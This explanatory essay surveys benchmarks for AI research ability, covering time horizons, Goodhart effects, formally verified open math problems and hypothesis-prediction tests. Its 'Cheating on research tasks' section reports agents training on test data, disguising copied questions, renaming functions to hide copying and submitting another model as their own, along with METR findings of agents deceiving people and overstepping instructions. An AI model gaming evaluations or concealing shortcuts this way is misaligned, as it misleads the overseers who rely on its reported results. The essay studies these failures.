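log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and a and b are constants that METR estimates for each model. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks, its horizon is eight hours. The model may finish an eight-hour task in minutes, and an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean it can take over any eight hours of a person's job.

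In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year. Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

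A strong model's horizon is hard to measure precisely because there are few long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that many of the human times for long tasks are guesses, and that models had come close to solving all the tasks in the set. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

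The growth rate of the time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

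Even if a doubling time is reliable, each doubling may not be an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The next tenfold increase may therefore be easier or harder than the last.

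### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The common modern version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen with a research agent even if it isn't trying to cheat. The agent tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, and the more it tries, the more likely it is to find one whose score overstates its quality.

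Suppose an ordinary candidate truly improves the result by 0 to 10 points, with every value equally likely, and the scorer measures the improvement correctly. One candidate in 1,000 happens to exploit a flaw in the scorer and scores 50 despite being worthless. The agent submits the highest-scoring candidate.

| Candidates tried | Average score of the winner | Average true improvement |
|---|---|---|
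| 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 13.7 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 35.3 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 49.7 | 0.1 |

The scorer correctly rates 99.9% of candidates and works very well when the agent has ten tries. But with 5,000 tries, the agent's reported score is at its highest even though what it submits is almost always worthless.

Some scoring errors are less harmful. If the scorer adds random noise to each result, and both the noise and the true quality follow bell curves with the same spread, then about half of the winner's apparent lead is luck, but trying more candidates still finds better ones on average. The danger comes from rare, large errors, which a designer is unlikely to notice by checking a sample of ordinary submissions.

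Lyu and colleagues tested two methods of heavy search, one that evolves a population of programs and one that keeps training the model on its own experimental results. Each task had three settings, one of which was hidden from the search. Scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden one fell. In the main experiment, where agents could run only three tests, improvements usually carried over to an unfamiliar setting. A benchmark that works well with a few attempts may thus fail with a hundred times as many, even with the same tasks and scorer.

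### Cheating on research tasks

Agents also break the rules outright. In *PostTrainBench*, a model judge checks each run's code and data for forbidden shortcuts. In one round of checks, it flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them directly, while others copied questions into their scripts and described them as synthetic examples. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model instead of its own.

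Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. *PostTrainBench* takes this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for this is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, and two of the agents that cheated were among the weakest. Some of the violations may also have been mistakes. The function-calling test stores its questions in a file labelled as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice and trained on them for three of the four base models. Flagged runs lose their scores, so GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 89% on that test is fair only if the judge missed no violations.

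Longer tasks give agents more opportunities to cheat and give evaluators more work to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes runs on long tasks that looked successful, but in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. METR found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. If an evaluator counts a run with cheating as a success, they will overestimate the model's time horizon.

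These cases weaken the main argument for a fixed measure, which is that nobody has to read the work. The verifier can still compute the score easily, but a person or another model has to read the code and judge whether the agent earned it.

### Do scores on parts predict success on projects?

Even if the score is honest and the measure is sound, it covers only one piece of a research project. The Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE) tests whether systems that do well on the pieces also do well on the whole. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* describes its 1,125 questions, which scientists wrote for 43 scenarios from their own research in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The models that answered these questions also worked through eight projects, in which they proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and used the results to refine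 their ideas.

GPT-5, the best of the models on the questions, averaged 0.66 across the scenarios, with scores ranging from 0.85 on planning how to synthesize a molecule to 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from magnetic-resonance data. An average can hide how much one weak step lowers a project's chance of success. If a project needs five steps that each succeed 85% of the time, and failures are independent, the project succeeds 44% of the time. If one of those steps instead succeeds 23% of the time, the figure drops to 12%.

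But the project results did not simply follow this arithmetic. Models with good scores on the synthesis questions failed at the synthesis project because the routes they proposed did not work. GPT-5 and two other models did poorly on questions about transition metal complexes, a class of metal compounds, but in another project they found the best ones among millions of possibilities. A likely reason is that in a project, a model that cannot predict a compound's properties can still propose the compound, see the result and try again, which a single question does not allow.

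SDE covers only eight projects and only models from 2025, so it cannot establish how strongly the two kinds of score are related in general. It does show that either kind can be a misleading guide to the other.

Zhang and colleagues describe SciCode, a benchmark that breaks scientific programming problems into smaller ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, solved 26.0% of the smaller problems but only 4.6% of the full ones. Zhang and colleagues also cover MLRC-Bench, in which ratings of a method's novelty had almost no correlation with its performance (−0.06). An agent chosen for its performance would not necessarily have original ideas.

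The gap persists with current models and ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them lead the group's own index of benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR time horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies reported. These ratios depend on the extrapolation, which converts scores on Epoch's index into horizons instead of using METR's own measurements, but only a very large error would remove a thirtyfold difference.

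### Making the score itself a scientific advance

*Progress over Points* (2025) proposes avoiding much of this problem by building benchmarks around what a field wants, so that a better score is itself an advance. An agent that improves the score has done something useful, whether or not the score predicts research ability.

The paper's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of quality as quickly as possible. The benchmark fixes the data and the starting code and checks for cheating while the program runs. Its creators used it to beat the existing record by 3 seconds and report that new algorithmic ideas emerged. AI systems have become much better at this kind of problem. *PostTrainBench* reports that in an earlier benchmark on the speedrun, the best agents recovered only 46% of the improvement that people had made, even with hints.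 Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project by Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline through a large automated search.

Rewarding improvement on a fixed measure is a good answer to the objection that benchmarks contain only solved problems. Nobody has published a solution that beats the current record, so contamination matters much less. The approach also works outside AI, for example on open mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check.

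This kind of benchmark is less convincing when the measured goal stands in for a larger one. Training a small language model 3 seconds faster is valuable mainly if the same idea helps to train large models, and Lyu and colleagues note that methods often help at small scale and then fail at a larger one. They require their scaled-down tasks to rank existing human methods in the published order, which is a sensible precaution but cannot guarantee that a new method will keep its advantage. Finding out requires running the large experiment, so the benchmark can no longer check the result with little compute.

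Records also make it hard to compare systems. Each improvement makes the next one harder, so an agent that takes 3 seconds off today's record may be better than one that took 10 seconds off last year's. The designers can start every agent from the same old code, but later agents may find and use the published improvements.

The larger limit is that someone still has to choose the measure, as the speedrun's organizers did. If the research question is why a model fails on scans from a new hospital, a benchmark designer could reward higher accuracy at that hospital. An agent might achieve this by training on more of the hospital's scans, without finding out why the original model failed.

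## Open problems in mathematics whose solutions can be checked

One way to score original work automatically is to check whether it beats a record on a fixed measure. Another is to pose open problems in mathematics, because a problem can stay unsolved for decades and still have a solution that a computer can check quickly. In most other sciences, new results take much longer to check.

### How a computer checks a new answer

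The easiest solutions to check are objects with stated properties. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The smallest unsolved size was 668 rows. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* records that a team of three people and Claude reported a matrix of this size in August 2026. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill in such a grid, too many to search, but a program can check a finished one in a few seconds at most by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. Researchers call this difference between finding and checking a solution the generator-verifier gap.

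Most open problems ask for a proof that something holds in every case. To check a proof automatically, someone must write both the statement and the proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, where every term has an exact definition. For example, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even means that if a = 2m and b = 2n for whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. The proof gives k = m + n and cites the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel checks that the rule applies and that the proof has no gaps. It checks a proof with millions of steps in the same way, so the grader doesn't have to follow the argument.

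The grader must check that the agent actually proved the conjecture. An agent could prove a statement that merely resembles it, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or fill a gap with Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against this with a program called Comparator, which compares the statement and definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel in a separate environment. A person still has to confirm that the trusted copy matches the original problem.

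Lean itself has flaws. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) points out that past bugs in its kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit the remaining problems. But he notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, while researchers have retracted several that came without one.

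### Results from 2026

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points give four such pairs if they form a unit square, and five if they form two unit equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than n. A single arrangement can't refute a claim about growth, so the disproof had to show that a family of arrangements keeps exceeding his bound. Adamczewski and Bloom count it among the AI solutions that mark a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research, because many mathematicians had worked on the problem and published partial results.

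The Jacobian conjecture fell in July, and its refutation is much easier to check. It concerns maps that turn several numbers into several others by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then the map has an inverse, so no two inputs can give the same output. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions:

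F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

A short calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The last coordinate of the second point's image, for instance, is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) calls this "an extremely quick verification" but thinks that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must be zero, while a general polynomial of degree seven, the degree of this map, has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

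The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November, settled a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many arithmetic operations a computation needs. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the determinant adds some products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. Efficient methods exist for computing the determinant of a large matrix. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exist for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any power of the matrix's size.

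Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds that the two companies' systems proved. For large n and some positive constant c, the permanent needs at least this many operations:

- Anthropic: exp(c (log n)^(4/3))
- OpenAI: exp(c (log n)^(5/4))

Both expressions eventually overtake any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals exp(k log n) and their exponents grow faster than log n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than the proofs show is necessary. No single example could demonstrate the theorem, because it is about what no computation can achieve. Both proofs have Lean versions, which in Aaronson's view certify them well beyond what a journal would normally require.

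### Benchmarks of unsolved problems

Famous successes are poor evidence of how often AI systems succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Tao observed that people announce successes but not failures, and often leave the cost and the amount of human guidance unclear. A benchmark can address these problems by fixing the tasks and budget in advance and reporting every failure.

HorizonMath has 113 problems, most of them unsolved. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, had AI agents search the literature for candidates, and human experts then narrowed the list. Each problem asks for a definite object or formula and is meant to resist standard algorithms. The verifiers score answers in three ways:

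- If the problem asks for an exact formula for a number, the formula's value must match a precise numerical estimate, usually to 20 decimal places.
- If it asks for a better bound, the answer must beat the best published one.
- If it asks for an object that nobody has found, the object must have every required property.

The last two checks are conclusive, but a numerical match is not a proof. The number e^(π√163), for instance, differs from a whole number by less than one part in 10^29. Wang and colleagues therefore treat matching formulas as strong conjectures. They also use a model judge to screen each answer, because models could reach the right number by numerical methods instead of finding a formula. The judge rejected 50 answers from one version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had passed the numerical check.

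The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved 13 of the 113 problems, or 11.5%. But seven of those were among ten already solved problems that Wang and colleagues included for calibration. The system solved six of the 103 unsolved problems, or 5.8%. Two of these six solutions improve published bounds and four are new formulas. Experts in the relevant fields have verified all six.

Working mathematicians propose the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that even the least notable problems must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on them. Every problem has its own verifier. Epoch gives each system four attempts per problem, but it retires a problem once someone solves it, and it publishes no percentage scores.

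The benchmark had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of them have no solution that its verifiers could accept. If the object required by a problem doesn't exist, the verifier cannot accept a proof of that. Verifiers are also difficult to write, and Epoch removed two problems in July because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions.

A verifier also can't determine how much of a solution came from people and how much from AI. When a team that used AI solved the inverse Galois problem for the Mathieu group M23, a long-standing question in algebra, one member said it would probably be impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch marked the problem as solved by humans. A month later it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. The Hadamard matrix problem provisionally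 counts as solved by AI until the team reports more about who contributed the main ideas.

Formal proofs allow a much wider choice of problems. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom reviewed 652 open problems on his website about Erdős's questions and chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting. These were written as 68 conjectures in Lean, and an AI system can solve each one by proving or disproving it. Each system had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

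With repeated attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the conjectures, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. One of the five, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of 2 have this property, and Erdős conjectured that no set of the same size could have a largest member smaller by more than a fixed factor. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any factor, some set has a largest member that is smaller by more than that factor. These scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean.

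*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) used a database built from scientific papers to find 46 open problems in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics, favouring problems whose solutions are comparatively easy to check. Agents had up to 12 hours per problem, without internet access. Four model judges then graded each written solution without using formal proofs or a reference answer. The judges also recorded partial progress, from trivial to breakthrough.

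GPT-6 Astra came first with an average solve rate of 14.0%. The four judges accepted 15, 13, 9 and 9 of its solutions, and they agreed on only eight. They differed even more about whether agents had overclaimed. Among Kimi-K3's 82 submissions, one judge found overclaiming in 33 and another in 60. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may share errors and that human experts still need to review the solutions. The 14.0% is thus weaker evidence than GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, where a solution counts only if Lean accepts the proof. Expert referees would be more reliable, but according to Adamczewski and Bloom, the First Proof project needed thirty of them to review 39 submissions.

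### What a correct solution leaves unmeasured

These results show that some original work can be scored. Once someone has stated a mathematical problem precisely, a verifier can check a solution that nobody has seen before. But people supplied the problems. Erdős and Valiant posed two of the famous ones, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement of the Jacobian result credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

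Choosing what to prove may be harder than proving it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". A lemma is an intermediate result that helps to prove a larger one. An agent that solves an open problem may well have to find its own lemmas, so the benchmarks test some of this skill. But they give no credit for a good lemma if the whole proof fails, or for a new conjecture that would occupy other mathematicians for years.

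A verifier also cannot determine whether a conjecture or definition is worth having. Lean will accept a correct proof about a definition that nobody has any use for. The benchmarks depend on experts to exclude such problems, and experts disagree. Bloom calls his own selection "a very personal and subjective judgement", and Litt, who sits on the editorial board, says in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that he does not care for some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch has removed one problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough, and another because a solution would not have been worth publishing.

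Mathematicians also want to know whether a solution contains ideas they can use elsewhere. Bloom wrote in his comments for Epoch that AI had so far succeeded with existing techniques, often used creatively. The unit distance result, for example, applied deep theorems from number theory to combinatorics. He added that a solution's importance may take years or decades to become clear. Forecasts about the kinds of proof AI can find can become outdated. In the same comments, Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, expected that for at least a year AI breakthroughs would be fairly short and consist mostly of counterexamples and rare objects. In November, Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

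A correct answer may also explain very little. The formula for the Jacobian counterexample gives no hint of why it works, but mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, which Tao sets out. It starts with the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product and three points go to the same place. A slight change to the polynomials cannot swap one factor for another, so the map still has an inverse near each point. Tao then restricts the polynomials so that three coordinates describe every pair, though he has no fully satisfying geometric reason why this last step works. A verifier would give the formula full marks with or without the explanation.

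The proof of the Riemann hypothesis presents the same problem on a far larger scale. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

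## Scoring hypotheses against answers already known

Outside mathematics, a program can rarely check whether a new hypothesis is true, so benchmark designers often test hypothesis generation on questions that scientists have already answered. They hide a published finding, show a model the evidence that came before it, and score how well the model's hypotheses match the finding.

The evidence given to the model can take several forms. Zhang and colleagues describe AI Idea Bench, a 2025 benchmark with 3,495 target papers. For each paper, the model must arrive at the main idea from a topic and the earlier papers that inspired the work. *Reconstruction* (2026) uses the paper's reference list instead. Abram suggests removing a paper's future-work section, then checking whether the model's proposals include those in the removed section.

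Other benchmarks, such as DiscoveryBench, give the model data to analyse. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists 264 DiscoveryBench tasks from real research and 903 synthetic ones. The benchmark's scorer splits each hypothesis into conditions, variables and a relationship. If the hidden finding is that mosquito numbers rise with rainfall in coastal towns, a model that leaves out the coastal towns gets the condition wrong. But a model can sometimes guess the finding from the question. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama 3 scored 12.1 on DiscoveryBench when it could analyse the data and 11.5 when it had no data.

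HypoBench, which has 194 datasets, depends less on matching known answers. According to *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), it also measures whether a hypothesis generalizes and helps predict outcomes.

### Testing a hypothesis by its consequences

Two people can describe the same mechanism in very different words, so comparing the wording of hypotheses is unreliable. In their benchmark MechHypoBench, Xie and colleagues instead compare what the hypotheses predict. Its 300 tasks draw on 244 papers and 150 real datasets.

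Each task starts with a mechanism from a paper. In one chemistry example, the mix of products from a reaction depends on the concentration of the ingredients, the catalyst's surface state and pretreatment, and the stage of the reaction. The designers turn the mechanism into equations, then take an unrelated real dataset and assign its variables to the roles in the mechanism. They use the equations to calculate an outcome for each record, with some added noise. The data keep the uneven sampling of real observations, but the designers know exactly what produced the outcomes. They also relabel the variables to make it harder for a model to recall the original paper.

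An agent has 30 minutes to study part of the data and write a hypothesis in any form. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then reads only the hypothesis and answers questions about conditions the agent never saw. For example, it might predict whether the outcome rises, falls or stays the same when only the concentration changes. The main score is the share of these questions on which the direction it considers most likely is correct.

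| What the second model reads | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The true mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| The true mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Hypotheses from the best agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Shuffled hypotheses, which don't fit the task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| An empty hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

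The two controls at the bottom show how much an agent can score without explaining anything. The best agent did clearly better than both. On hard tasks, however, every general-purpose agent not using GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 28% and 34%, worse than the shuffled hypotheses. One reason is that agents failed to produce a valid hypothesis in 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks, and each failure received the empty hypothesis's score. Another is probably the way hard tasks were chosen. In each one, simple overall trends give the wrong direction on at least six of ten questions, so an agent that reports those trends will do worse than one that writes about something irrelevant.

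A second score penalizes confident errors. It averages −log p, where p is the probability the second model gives to the correct direction. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, while a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. The shuffled hypotheses did worse than the empty ones on this score because they led the second model to be confidently wrong.

Xie and colleagues also gave two agents summaries of how the outcome varied across conditions. On a sample of 40 tasks, both agents' main scores rose by 10 percentage points. The summaries contained no new observations, so the agents had evidently missed useful patterns in the data. Ten reviewers rated the tasks for qualities such as clarity and scientific coherence, but no scientists attempted them, so it is hard to know how bad the agents' scores are.

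### Twenty hypotheses and one published answer

In MechHypoBench, the designers know the whole mechanism, whereas designers who hide a published finding know only what someone has published. Suppose there are twenty plausible reasons why a model that reads medical scans fails at a new hospital. Three are true: the scanners differ, the patients are older, and the hospital labels its images by a different rule. Researchers have published only the finding about scanners, so that is the reference answer. Each system proposes five hypotheses and scores 1 if the list includes the reference answer.

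| Five hypotheses proposed | True hypotheses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both unpublished truths and three false ones | 2 | 0 |
| The published truth and four false ones | 1 | 1 |
| Five chosen at random | 0.75 on average | 0.25 on average |

The system that found the most true hypotheses gets the lowest score, below random guessing. This kind of mismatch is not rare, since 47% of the random lists that score zero contain at least one true hypothesis.

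Using many tasks would average out luck, but it wouldn't remove the bias towards hypotheses that scientists chose to test and publish. The scores would still rank systems correctly if every system found unpublished truths as readily as published ones, but that seems unlikely because a system that imitates a field's habits would have an advantage over one that finds what the field has overlooked.

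Designers can avoid the problem by planting several answers in artificial data. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) does this, so it can report that its agent missed 172 planted hypotheses. With real data, nobody would know about the true hypotheses that both the agent and the scientists had missed.

### Predicting the results of experiments

A benchmark can also avoid crediting only one of several true answers by describing an experiment and having the model predict its result. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and had AI systems and people predict which had worked better. They tested on 1,585 pairs published after their base model's training data ended. In language processing, a version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task and given a tool for finding papers was right 64.4%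 of the time, while human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The system was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have read.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) covers physics, biology and chemistry. Experts turned recent papers into 405 questions, which took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options, and the rest require either a number or a written answer that a model judge grades with a rubric. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and a separate group of experts scored about 20%. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn roughly 10 to 13% of the total score.

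The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could predict a result correctly. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they thought the result was. A laboratory could use the experts' predictions to skip some experiments, but it would not know which of the models' predictions to trust. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old.

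Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested more recent models on new experiments. AI models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight old data-science competitions, and the researchers measured the effect of each change. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, accounting for about half of the variation in results. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the change with the best prediction would on average achieve 70% (√0.49) of the best change's gain over the average change.

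These numbers may be somewhat inflated because half of the ideas were attempts to make the program worse, which may be easier for a model to spot than the failures among sincere attempts to improve it. Accuracy also varied widely, with an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Some error is unavoidable because repeating an experiment can give different results. In a similar test, Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this error by running 24 experiments nine times each.

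Social science looks more predictable. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasts.

Prediction is a useful skill for a scientist and is fairly easy to score. But each prediction starts from an existing idea, so the scores measure how well a model judges ideas, not how well it comes up with them.

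### Predicting which papers and ideas succeed

Some designers test a model's judgement by having it rank finished papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) show a model the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and ask it to pick the one with more citations. GPT-5.4 was right on 81.6% of the pairs, and a much smaller model they trained on citation data was right on 82.7%. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were published after the papers in its training examples.

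In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced 120 management papers to their research question and theory, then asked models and people to guess which of four journal tiers had published each one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Eleven leading models averaged 31.1%, while a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time. A small model trained on 4,479 labelled examples reached 59.2%.

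The small model beat the editors at predicting where a paper had appeared, which is not quite the same as judging its quality. It had also been trained on thousands of examples labelled by publication venue. The editors' vote combined only about three opinions per paper, so a larger panel might have done better.

A model can also produce its own ideas for designers to compare with later papers. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, gave an AI system papers from before June 2023 and searched the next 30 months of AI research for papers similar to its ideas. Each later paper has a score:

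score = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

Citations are scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other papers, and venue is 1 for a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the score of its best match, or zero if nothing matches. Ideas from a system that searched the literature averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the same model without a search tool. The median for the system with search was 0.403, the score an idea gets for matching a conference paper with hardly any citations. Ideas therefore often get credit for matching an ordinary published paper, even though the score is meant to measure impact.

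Among ideas from the system with search, those a model judge rated more novel tended to score lower. Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. That may be true, but a really new idea is also less likely to match someone else's paper within 30 months. Jiang acknowledges that the method could undervalue revolutionary ideas.

Vague ideas, by contrast, have an advantage because they match many papers. Li and colleagues had models propose five ideas for each of 52 topics at 12 dates, then searched for matches among papers from roughly the next four months. With the most successful method, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 75.6% of cases. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from 2024, had one in 95.4%. A model judge that had not seen the later papers rated Qwen's ideas as much broader. Across all the forecasts in this check, 20.5% of the most specific ideas had a match,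 compared with 40.6% of the broadest.

Even people struggle to decide what counts as a match. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, eight annotators had an agreement score of 0.135, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Citations as a stand-in for value

Citations are popular with benchmark designers because they are public and easy to count. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and also reflect the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. They use the journal's tier instead, which is available as soon as a paper appears but is also only a proxy for quality.

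The delay makes it hard to test current models. *MIRAI* (2026) predicts which papers from 2025 and early 2026 will have the most impact over five years, so nobody can check the predictions until the 2030s. Even five years is too short to measure the impact of discoveries that other scientists recognize late.

Matching a later paper doesn't show that an idea is important either. In *PreScience* (2026), models described the contribution of a future paper, and their scores hardly depended on how often other researchers later cited it. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) instead estimates an idea's potential from the citations that similar papers received. AI ideas averaged 0.387 on this measure, compared with 0.492 for human papers that followed up the same earlier work. But the measure's correlation with human papers' own citations was only 0.155, so the difference is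 weak evidence about whether AI or human ideas would have more impact.

### Contamination and hindsight

Contamination threatens all these tests, because they assume that the model doesn't already know the answer. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search and used only papers published after March 2025. This doesn't fully prevent contamination, because authors often discuss their results before publication. Abram points out that information about a paper can also appear in Reddit posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks.

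A simpler mistake is to set the cutoff date before the model's training data ends. Jiang tested a model with training data up to December 2023, six months after the date meant to separate the past from the future. The model could have been trained on papers from the first fifth of the period it was supposed to predict.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent. Proving that a model hasn't already seen the answers is also difficult. *IdeaScientist* (2026) questioned each of five models on ten later papers, and no model recognized any of them. But a model could still remember a paper's method without recognizing its title, as the study acknowledges.

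The size of the problem varies. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tested models on past events and found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5. But in *PreScience*, scores changed only modestly from the month before each model's training cutoff to the month after, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Famous papers are probably the riskiest test material. *SciImpact* (2026), a benchmark for predicting scientific impact, acknowledges that models may simply recognize prizewinning or highly cited work.

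Hindsight also affects the choice of evidence, and testing on later papers doesn't prevent this. Researchers compile a paper's reference list after they have had the idea, so a model given the list already knows which few dozen of the millions of existing papers matter. A scientist starting a new project has to find the relevant evidence without knowing the answer. In SciPredict, background facts chosen by experts who had read the results raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points. When the models had to supply their own, their accuracy usually fell.

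### Invented worlds with planted rules

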